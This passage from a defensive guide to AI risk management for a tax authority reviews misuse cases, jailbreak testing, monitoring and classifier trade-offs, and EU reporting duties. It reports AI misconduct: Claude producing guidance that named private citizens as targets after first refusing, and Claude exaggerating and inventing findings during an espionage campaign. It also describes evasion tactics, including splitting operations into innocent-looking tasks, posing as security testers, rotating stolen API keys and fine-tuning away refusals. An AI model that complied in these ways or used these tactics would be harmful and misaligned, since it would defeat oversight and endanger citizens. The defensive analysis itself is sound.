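A case officer at the tax authority could ask the model for a list of everyone in town who claimed a deduction for gifts to an opposition party. Police have already used AI to profile citizens. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese municipal cyber police unit that used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A user from a police academy asked for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting produced guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive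 questioning and close monitoring.

An outsider with a stolen account has the same access as its owner, and their activity is logged under the owner's name. A criminal with an officer's password could ask the authority's model to find pensioners who are owed large refunds and write to them in the authority's style. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used stolen API keys to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month. The hacktivist switched between keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. They got into at least 14 of 42 targets, and one set of about 140,000 stolen records included people's political opinions.

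Someone with a copy of the weights can train away the model's refusals and run it without monitoring. An engineer who left the authority with its fine-tuned model could sell advice on how to word false claims. The closest documented government case is in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards and can write a dossier on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished platform uses local models and kept running. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone had removed those models' safeguards.

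### The Claude Code campaign and newer cases

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful break-ins.

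1. People chose the targets. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.
2. Claude mapped a target's network, found a weakness and prepared an attack. In one example this took one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.
3. Claude broke in, collected passwords and tested where they worked. People approved access to especially sensitive systems.
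4. Claude searched databases and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies. A person approved what to take.

Anthropic estimates, partly from the speed and volume of requests, that Claude did 80–90 percent of the tactical work. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results.

The attackers split the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic detected them from the sustained pattern of activity, which a filter that judges one request at a time would have missed.

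Later reports describe a similar split of work between user and model, though the model's share varies a lot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, and Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes a fake research centre run by Russians.

| Case | What the model did | What people did |
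|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, targeting more than 20 organisations | Built phishing sites, sorted stolen data, and rewrote malware whenever security products detected it | Chose each target and adjusted the automated workflows |
| The hacktivist | Helped to write a new exploit and build a search engine for stolen personal data | One person chose the targets and published the data |
| Chinese smear campaign against a Japanese politician | Refused to plan it, but was later asked to polish a progress report | Apparently ran the campaign without ChatGPT |
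| Russian research centre in Latin America | Produced fake leaked documents | Local employees, unaware of the Russian connection, did much of the published research |

The smear campaign shows that a model's refusal may not stop a user. The model refused to help in mid-October 2025, but by the end of the month the user had a report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI also found references to locally run Chinese open-weight models in the user's wider work. The campaign seems to have had little effect, since the posts OpenAI found drew almost no attention.

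Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments to industrial-scale use of AI. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67 percent of them had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). It is hard to tell from this how common misuse is, because the figures cover only the accounts Anthropic caught, and it chose the detailed case studies because they were unusual.

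### Current tests of safeguards

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets around a model's safety rules. A universal jailbreak works for almost any forbidden request, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it.

Safeguards on the best hosted models have become much harder to break. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an improvement of about 40-fold. The institute's testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

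AI companies differ widely in how well their models resist misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the July tests, with no universal jailbreak found below about $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not withstand every attack, and the costs varied more than a hundredfold. A cost of $14,000 would deter a curious employee, but probably not a foreign intelligence service.

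Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. One likely reason is that a downloaded model relies only on its training, without the filters that surround a hosted model. Davies also found that general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in models' resistance, so the authority can't assume that a more capable model will be safer.

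The 15-fold figure doesn't measure the effect of further training, which can weaken a model's refusals even if nobody intends it to. CFG observes that removing refusals on purpose takes little effort. The authority should run the same set of forbidden requests before and after each round of fine-tuning and investigate any fall in the refusal rate.

Even a perfect score on these tests would leave a gap, because they cover dangers such as weapons and hacking, not misuse that looks like routine work. Developers concentrate on the worst of these dangers. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A request to summarise a taxpayer's income and family circumstances is normal work at a tax authority, and the model can't detect from the wording whether the taxpayer is the officer's former wife.

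### What NIST's proof establishes

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every possible prompt. The proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement.

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.
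2. Only finitely many computer programs have a length of n or less. Some forbidden prompts are therefore so complicated that no program this short can print them.
3. Suppose a checker could prove this about one such prompt. A simple program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, and print that prompt.
4. If n is large, the simple program is itself shorter than n, which is a contradiction. So the checker can never prove the statement, although it is true.

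Vassilev concludes that some prompts will get past any fixed guardrails, and gives a second version for models that accept prompts of limited length. This conclusion goes further than the four steps support. They show that a checker can't verify certain facts about how complicated a forbidden prompt is, but a filter can block the prompt without those facts. A filter that blocks everything would be useless, but it is a fixed rule that no attack gets past.

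The conclusion is still a sensible working assumption, since the UK testers got past every system. But the proof gives no method of attack, success rate or estimate of the cost. It doesn't show that guardrails are useless, or that an officer can use a clever prompt to open a tax file they don't have database access to.

NIST concludes that defenders should keep searching for attack prompts that work, keep updating the guardrails, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have. The tax authority would therefore need to pay for regular tests as long as the model is in use, so the register should list the response cost as an annual figure.

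### Who watches a model that the operator hosts

A commercial provider looks for misuse across all its customers. Software flags suspicious requests, and investigators examine the accounts and close them if necessary. Providers also warn one another. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing fake grassroots political posts in Kenya.

The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see what a tax authority's staff ask it, so nobody outside the authority will notice an officer using it to build a list of opposition donors. The authority has to supply its own classifiers and investigators, and decide who can suspend an account. Unlike an outside provider, it knows each user's job and caseload, which helps it spot misuse.

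Local hosting also removes an outside check on the authority. The Chinese police units that broke Anthropic's rules may have been following their employer's orders. If the authority's own managers asked for the list of donors, its investigators would be reporting the misuse to the people who ordered it. A data protection regulator or another independent body should therefore be able to inspect the logs and receive complaints from staff.

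### Comparing the controls

Purpose-based access requires a recognised reason for each search, such as a case number, and returns only the records that the reason justifies. A classifier is software that scores the user's request, the model's answer or both for signs of abuse. The ratings in the table are rough judgements, and the authority should measure its own false alarms.

| Control | What it catches | What it misses | False alarms | Cost to staff privacy |
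|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-based access | Searches unrelated to the officer's work | Misuse of a case the officer is handling | Some, when officers cover for colleagues | Low: it records a reason for each search |
| Input classifier | Openly abusive requests and familiar jailbreaks | Innocent wording, and jobs split into small tasks | Many, because abuse is rare | Medium: software reads every question |
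| Output classifier | Revealing answers, such as a long list of names, however the user asked | Small disclosures | Many in teams that work with lists | Medium: software reads every answer |
| Rate limits | Bulk copying and automated use | Slow snooping | Few, except in filing week | Low: they need only a count |
| Log review | Patterns across days and accounts | Anything the reviewers don't look for | Depends on how they choose what to read | High: colleagues read the questions |

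Purpose-based access is the best starting point for the tax authority. No case number would justify a search for opposition donors, so the system would refuse it however the officer worded the request. Rate limits are easy to add, but none of these controls works on a copy of the model running elsewhere.

Log review intrudes most on staff, who may stop asking the model honest questions if they think their manager is reading them. The authority could replace names in the logs with codes and require a second person's approval to reveal a name. It should also log what the reviewers read, because they can see confidential tax data and could misuse it.

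### One million requests

Most of a classifier's alerts will be false, as a file scanner's are, because nearly everything it checks is harmless. If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are abusive, a classifier that detects 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will produce 95 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones.

1. It correctly flags 100 × 0.95, or 95 abusive requests, and misses five.
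2. It wrongly flags 999,900 × 0.01, or 9,999 legitimate requests.
3. That makes 10,094 alerts, of which fewer than 1 in 100 are real.

If the authority's 8,000 staff each asked 20 questions a day, they would make a million requests in just over six working days and set off about 1,600 alerts a day. Checking these alerts at ten minutes each would take 34 full-time employees. If the classifier blocked requests instead of raising alerts, it would stop about 1,600 legitimate requests a day.

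A better classifier that cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would still produce 1,095 alerts, of which only about 1 in 12 would be real.

A second check can help more. If it keeps 90 percent of the real alerts and 2 percent of the false ones, about 86 real alerts and 200 false ones remain, which one person could handle. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two language models reading the same question may well make the same mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence, such as whether the taxpayer is in the officer's caseload.

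The authority can also count alerts by person. Over a million requests, the average officer makes 125 and sets off one or two false alarms. If five officers each make 20 abusive requests, the classifier will flag about 19 from each of them. With a threshold of eight alerts, the authority would probably find all five, and false alarms would put fewer than one innocent officer in the whole organisation over the threshold on average. Reviewers would then need to read only a few people's requests.

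Some jobs trigger more false alarms than others. A fraud investigator may set them off all day, so the authority should compare officers with others in the same job and ask for an explanation before suspending anyone. An officer's single search for a former partner will never reach the threshold, and only the caseload check is likely to stop it.

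## A complete register for one organisation

The tax authority has sorted its 80 risks with a matrix and estimated yearly losses for twelve of them. These twelve cover every kind of attack and failure described so far. All the figures are invented, and amounts are in millions of the authority's currency. The team is 90 percent sure that any loss would fall within the range shown, and it calculates the average as it did for the stolen password.

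| Scenario | Times a year | Loss each time | Expected yearly loss | Main controls | Residual loss | Owner | Warning indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password: a criminal copies taxpayer records | 0.3 | 1–20 | 2.03 | Hardware keys, searches limited to the officer's caseload | 0.68 | Director of case operations | Failed logins, searches outside a caseload |
| Server intrusion: an attacker exploits a new flaw in the gateway or model server | 0.15 | 1–30 | 1.40 | Urgent patches within two days, outbound traffic blocked | 0.47 | Head of infrastructure | Exploited flaws still open after two days |
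| Mass letter fraud: hidden instructions in many letters redirect refunds | 0.2 | 1–15 | 1.09 | A phone call to the taxpayer before any change of bank account | 0.11 | Head of refunds | The same new account in several cases |
| Agent exceeds its limits: it changes or deletes cases uninstructed | 3 | 0.01–1 | 0.80 | Reversible actions, a tool for returning impossible cases | 0.27 | Head of AI operations | Blocked actions, unusually long tasks |
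| Search leak: staff see restricted files | 2 | 0.05–1 | 0.68 | The same search limits as for the stolen password | 0.07 | Head of records | Planted fake records in answers |
| Tampered download: a malicious model or package gets in | 0.1 | 1–20 | 0.68 | Internal mirror, fixed versions, a three-day wait | 0.14 | Head of software | Files with the wrong hash |
| Staff misuse: an officer snoops or compiles lists | 4 | 0.02–0.5 | 0.65 | A case number for every search, alerts counted by person | 0.24 | Head of internal integrity | More alerts than colleagues in the same job |
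| Supplier cut-off: a foreign company withdraws software or support | 0.01 | 10–100 | 0.40 | Spare processors, an independent copy of the data | 0.20 | Head of procurement | New sanctions, failed licence checks |
| Filing-week outage: a thief or faulty agent uses up the processors | 0.3 | 0.3–3 | 0.36 | Usage limits, separate power monitoring | 0.12 | Head of infrastructure | Power use that doesn't match the listed jobs |
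| False documents: a company's filings distort answers about tax law | 0.5 | 0.1–2 | 0.34 | Source labels, legal answers only from official guidance | 0.10 | Head of legal guidance | Legal answers that quote a taxpayer |
| Copied fraud score: a criminal works out how the score is calculated | 0.05 | 1–15 | 0.27 | Staff see "check" or "don't check" instead of a score | 0.05 | Head of fraud analysis | Long runs of nearly identical claims |
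| Weight theft: someone copies the fine-tuned model | 0.02 | 2–30 | 0.22 | One storage location, two signatures for each copy | 0.11 | Head of AI operations | Unapproved copies, large outbound transfers |

Staff misuse is the most frequent risk, but it ranks seventh because each case costs so little. A supplier cut-off happens once a century and still ranks above the filing-week outage. Only the stolen password and the server intrusion exceed the authority's limit of 1 million a year for a single risk to taxpayer records. The other 68 risks, including a break-in by another organisation's agents, keep their matrix ratings for now.

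The evidence behind the estimates varies a lot in quality.

| Risk | What informed the estimate |
|---|---|
| Stolen password | The theft of Drift's access tokens in 2025, which showed how much data a stolen credential can expose; the frequency is a guess |
| Server intrusion | Decoy servers that drew a malicious request within five hours, and the days or weeks that patches take |
| Mass letter fraud | A public competition in which at least half of the successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again |
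| Agent exceeds its limits | The OpenAI, Anthropic and Replit incidents; the rate is invented |
| Search leak | The Irish cyber agency's warning about overly permissive access |
| Tampered download | The LiteLLM attack, which had an 11 percent chance of reaching a system rebuilt daily |
| Staff misuse | Documented police cases; small searches rarely come to light |
| Supplier cut-off | The Nayara case, which shows that it can happen but gives no rate |
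| Filing-week outage | Miners that took 60 percent of other people's processors |
| False documents | Laboratory attacks that worked 97 percent of the time |
| Copied fraud score | A 2016 study that recovered similar small models exactly |
| Weight theft | RAND's interviews, in which experts said most advanced state attacks stay secret |

The frequency estimates deserve the most suspicion, because hardly any of this evidence shows how often an event would happen to this authority. Most of it shows that an event is possible or how bad it could be.

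### Choosing controls with 2 million a year

The residual losses are based on the authority paying for every control, which would cost 2.57 million a year, but it has only 2 million. It should compare controls instead of risks, because one control can reduce several risks. For example, limiting searches to an officer's caseload reduces the risk from both stolen passwords and search leaks.

| Control | Yearly cost | Loss avoided | Avoided per 1 spent | Funded | Funded if misuse is three times as common |
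|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide exact fraud scores | 0.02 | 0.22 | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Phone call before a bank change | 0.20 | 0.98 | 4.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware keys and search limits | 0.50 | 1.96 | 3.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Package mirror and fixed versions | 0.15 | 0.54 | 3.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Reversible actions and returned cases | 0.20 | 0.53 | 2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Usage limits and power monitoring | 0.10 | 0.24 | 2.4 | Yes | No |
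| Source labels | 0.10 | 0.24 | 2.4 | Yes | No |
| Case numbers and alert counts | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.6 | No | Yes |
| Fast patching and blocked traffic | 0.65 | 0.93 | 1.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted storage for weights | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.1 | No | No |
| Spare processors and data copy | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.7 | No | No |

The authority can avoid more losses by buying fast patching than by working down the list. The first eight controls cost 1.52 million, and adding patching would exceed the budget. Skipping patching and buying the two cheaper controls below it would bring the cost to 1.92 million and avoid 5.4 million in losses. For the same 1.92 million, the authority can buy patching and leave out those two controls and the misuse controls. This avoids 5.6 million in losses and also brings server intrusion under the limit of 1 million.

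Staff misuse is the risk whose frequency the team knows least about. If it happens 12 times a year instead of four, the expected loss rises to 1.94 million, also above the limit, and the misuse controls move from eighth place to third. The authority would then fund them by giving up usage limits and source labels. Even five cases a year would justify this change, so the original choice has little support.

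Investigators could check a month of searches for taxpayers who share an officer's surname or address. A random sample of searches wouldn't settle the question, because staff ask about 40 million questions a year and a sample would almost never contain a relevant case.

Costs should include staff time, which can exceed the price of the technology. Dividing the work among four agents to defend against hidden instructions could take each officer an extra ten minutes a day. Across all 8,000 staff, that equals about 167 full-time jobs, or 8.3 million a year at an invented 50,000 per job. This is almost as much as the expected loss from all twelve risks together, which is 8.9 million. The authority should therefore start with the teams that handle large refunds, and rely on the phone call elsewhere until it has made the extra step quicker.

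### When one event causes several losses

The authority can add up expected losses even when the risks are linked, as long as it counts each loss only once. Avoiding double counting is hard when each risk has a separate row.

Suppose a criminal steals an administrator's account, gets into the servers, copies the weights and shuts down the system in filing week. The average losses in those three rows add up to 21.4 million. But if the server and weight rows both include 3 million for the same investigation, the real total is 18.4 million. The total could also be higher than 21.4 million, for example if the criminal deletes the logs and recovery takes longer.

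The sum also doesn't show how likely all three events are to happen in the same year. If they were independent, this would happen about once in 1,400 years. If half of all weight thefts began with a stolen administrator account and led to the other two events, it would happen at least once a century. A reserve fund based on the first figure would be much too small.

The team should therefore group the rows by what could trigger them together:

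- **A stolen administrator account** could lead to server intrusion, search leaks, weight theft and an outage.
- **A weakness in the base model** could affect every agent at once, making letter fraud, false documents and uninstructed actions more likely.
- **A malicious software update** could steal passwords and open the servers to an intruder.
- **The loss of a supplier** could also stop security patches.
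- **The departure of a few specialists** would make almost every incident harder to detect.

Some causes can affect other organisations as well as the authority. Thapa and colleagues warn of "common-mode" risk, in which a compromised model or supplier can harm otherwise independent organisations. If the health ministry runs the same base model, the authority can't count on borrowing the ministry's system in an emergency. Thapa and colleagues describe "bounded deployment", which limits the damage by restricting what an AI system may do and what it can connect to.

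AIUC, an insurer of AI systems, suggests measuring how many kinds of financial action an agent can start, and the maximum value and speed of its transactions. If the authority's agents could release refunds no faster than 2 million an hour, a fault that staff stopped within ten minutes would cost at most about 330,000, whatever caused it.

Senior managers need to see these groups, or they may mistake one large risk for several small ones. A NIST draft, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), explains how technology risk registers can feed into a risk profile for the whole organisation. The stolen administrator account belongs in that profile as a single entry.

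### Testing the register against public incidents

Rereading a risk register won't reveal the risks missing from it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined whether companies had warned investors about AI risks before those risks caused harm, and a register's owner could borrow its method.

1. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings that 328 companies had made to the US securities regulator.
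2. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk. A human coder checked samples and largely agreed with them.
3. For 1,901 incidents, the company involved had filings from both before and after. The researchers checked whether each set of filings mentioned that type of risk.

In half of the 1,901 cases, the company did not mention the risk before or after. In 44.5 percent it mentioned the risk both times, and in 5.2 percent only afterwards. The filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation and surveillance.

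Chance doesn't explain the gap. Companies had warned in advance of 1 percent of the harms to society, compared with 29 percent when the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents. Companies that only used an AI system had also given advance warning less often than companies that only supplied one, in 24 percent of cases against 58 percent.

The researchers attribute this to companies disclosing harms that could cost them money. The authority's register has the same bias, because its loss column includes only the authority's own costs. A family that waits six months for a refund may suffer badly while costing the authority almost nothing. The register should have another column for how many taxpayers are affected and how seriously.

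The twelve rows have other gaps when compared with the 24 types. The register covers privacy, security flaws, fraud and, through staff misuse, surveillance. It has no row for discrimination, false information that no attacker planted, or officers who trust the model too much. Huwyler's list adds drift, which at the authority would mean that answers become less accurate as tax law changes.

Somebody has to own the risks of serious errors and discrimination, even if the security team leaves them to another department. A model that answers 160,000 questions a day and gets one in a thousand seriously wrong makes 160 serious mistakes daily. Discrimination can do even more damage. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and one of its risk scores used nationality as a factor. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

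The test works only if the categories are narrow, because a register with one row called "AI misuse" would pass it easily. When Allmendinger and colleagues replaced the 24 types with seven broad ones, the share of harms to society that companies had missed fell from 98 to 58 percent, although the filings were the same.

The study can't be used to estimate how often each risk occurs, because it covers companies that file with the US regulator, not public authorities, and the databases depend on what journalists report. Misuse made up 43 percent of all incidents but only 8 percent of the subset of 1,901, largely because many reports of misuse named no company.

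### What should trigger a review

The authority should review the whole register once a year, after filing week. Some events can't wait that long.

- **A new or newly fine-tuned model** reopens every estimate based on tests of the old one, including letter fraud, agents that exceed their limits and tampered downloads.
- **A new tool or permission** can give an agent a dangerous combination of powers. Memory that lasts between conversations should count as a new tool.
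- **An incident or near-miss** calls for a new estimate, even if it happened at another organisation with similar software.
- **A change of supplier**, or a supplier's new owner or country, affects remote access, foreign legal orders and the chance of a cut-off.

A warning indicator that passes its threshold should also prompt a review of that row.

Organisations often make little or no change to their risk descriptions after an incident. Where companies in the study had already disclosed a risk, 45 percent left the passage unchanged afterwards and another 44 percent revised it only in general terms. The authority could require the row's owner to change a number after each incident or explain in writing why none should change.

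The size of the change depends on how much the team trusted its first estimate. Suppose it gives its guess of 0.3 password thefts a year the same weight as five years of records, or 1.5 thefts. If one theft occurs in the next year, the new estimate is 2.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.42 a year, and the expected loss rises from 2.0 million to 2.8 million. If none occurs, the estimate falls to 0.25 and the expected loss to 1.7 million. This weighting lets new evidence change the budget but prevents one bad week from dominating it.

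### Reporting deadlines for an operator in the EU

If the authority is in an EU country, a single incident may trigger several reporting deadlines. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* lists laws under which organisations must currently report security incidents, including the cybersecurity directive NIS2 and the GDPR.

| Law | What must be reported | Deadline | Who reports |
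|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | A significant security incident | Early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report within a month of the notification | The authority, if its country's law covers it |
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | The authority |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The system's provider |
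| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The model's developer |

Except for the final NIS2 report, the deadlines in the first three rows run from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident. If it discovers a theft at 6 p.m. on a Friday, it must send an early warning by 6 p.m. on Saturday, so the person named in the register has to be reachable at weekends.

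NIS2 and the GDPR clearly apply to operators. The last two duties in the table come from the AI Act, and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) treats them as separate. The Article 55 duty falls on the company that trained the base model. The Article 73 duty falls on the "provider" of a system, which, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, can be a public authority that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. The tax authority probably becomes a provider by building its own system around an open-weight model. If it had bought a finished service, it would usually be only a user.

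Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems. The Act's introduction excludes tax authorities' administrative systems from the high-risk category for law enforcement, so an assistant that handles refunds probably falls outside that category. A system that decides who qualifies for essential public benefits would be high-risk.

The dates changed in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the rules for high-risk uses such as benefits apply from 2 December 2027. A public authority's system already in service by then has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly after the 2027 date. Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but it seems to have little practical effect on these systems until the high-risk rules apply. Replacing the model could bring the authority's deadline forward by more than two years, which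 is another reason for a new model to trigger a review.

Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. This is another reason to copy a suspect machine before changing it. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

The security and privacy deadlines may change too. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* describes a European Commission proposal to extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require notice only of high-risk breaches. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they want one entry point for reports in each country instead of one for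 the whole EU. Negotiations with the European Parliament can't begin until it agrees its own position, so the authority should keep to the existing deadlines.

### Comparison with a published catalogue

The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), whose members include financial companies, publishes a catalogue of AI risks that is useful to compare with the register. It released version 3 in October (FINOS, 2026).

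The two overlap on most attacks. The catalogue includes prompt injection, poisoned data, tampered models and information leaks through the retrieval store. In one of its examples, which is almost the same as the bakery case, a customer's request manipulates an agent into sending a payment to the attacker's account.

FINOS also lists wrong answers and discrimination, two of the risks that the comparison with incident data showed were missing from the register. Since two separate checks have now found the same gaps, the authority should add these rows before refining any existing estimate. The catalogue also has an entry for poisoned agent memory, which the authority will need if its agents begin to remember earlier conversations.

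Local control makes some entries less important. FINOS warns that a provider may change its model without telling customers, which can't happen to weights that the authority holds itself. It also warns of attacks that run up a customer's bill, which matter less when the authority owns the processors.

Like the threat catalogues described earlier, the entries on wrong answers and agents give no frequency. They also omit the loss and the owner. This is reasonable for a catalogue that many banks share, since a frequency that suits one bank would mislead another.

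The catalogue changes quickly, so the authority should compare each new version with its own register. FINOS (2025) added six pairs of risks and safeguards for agents in November 2025, and an operator that had copied the list a month earlier would have missed them.
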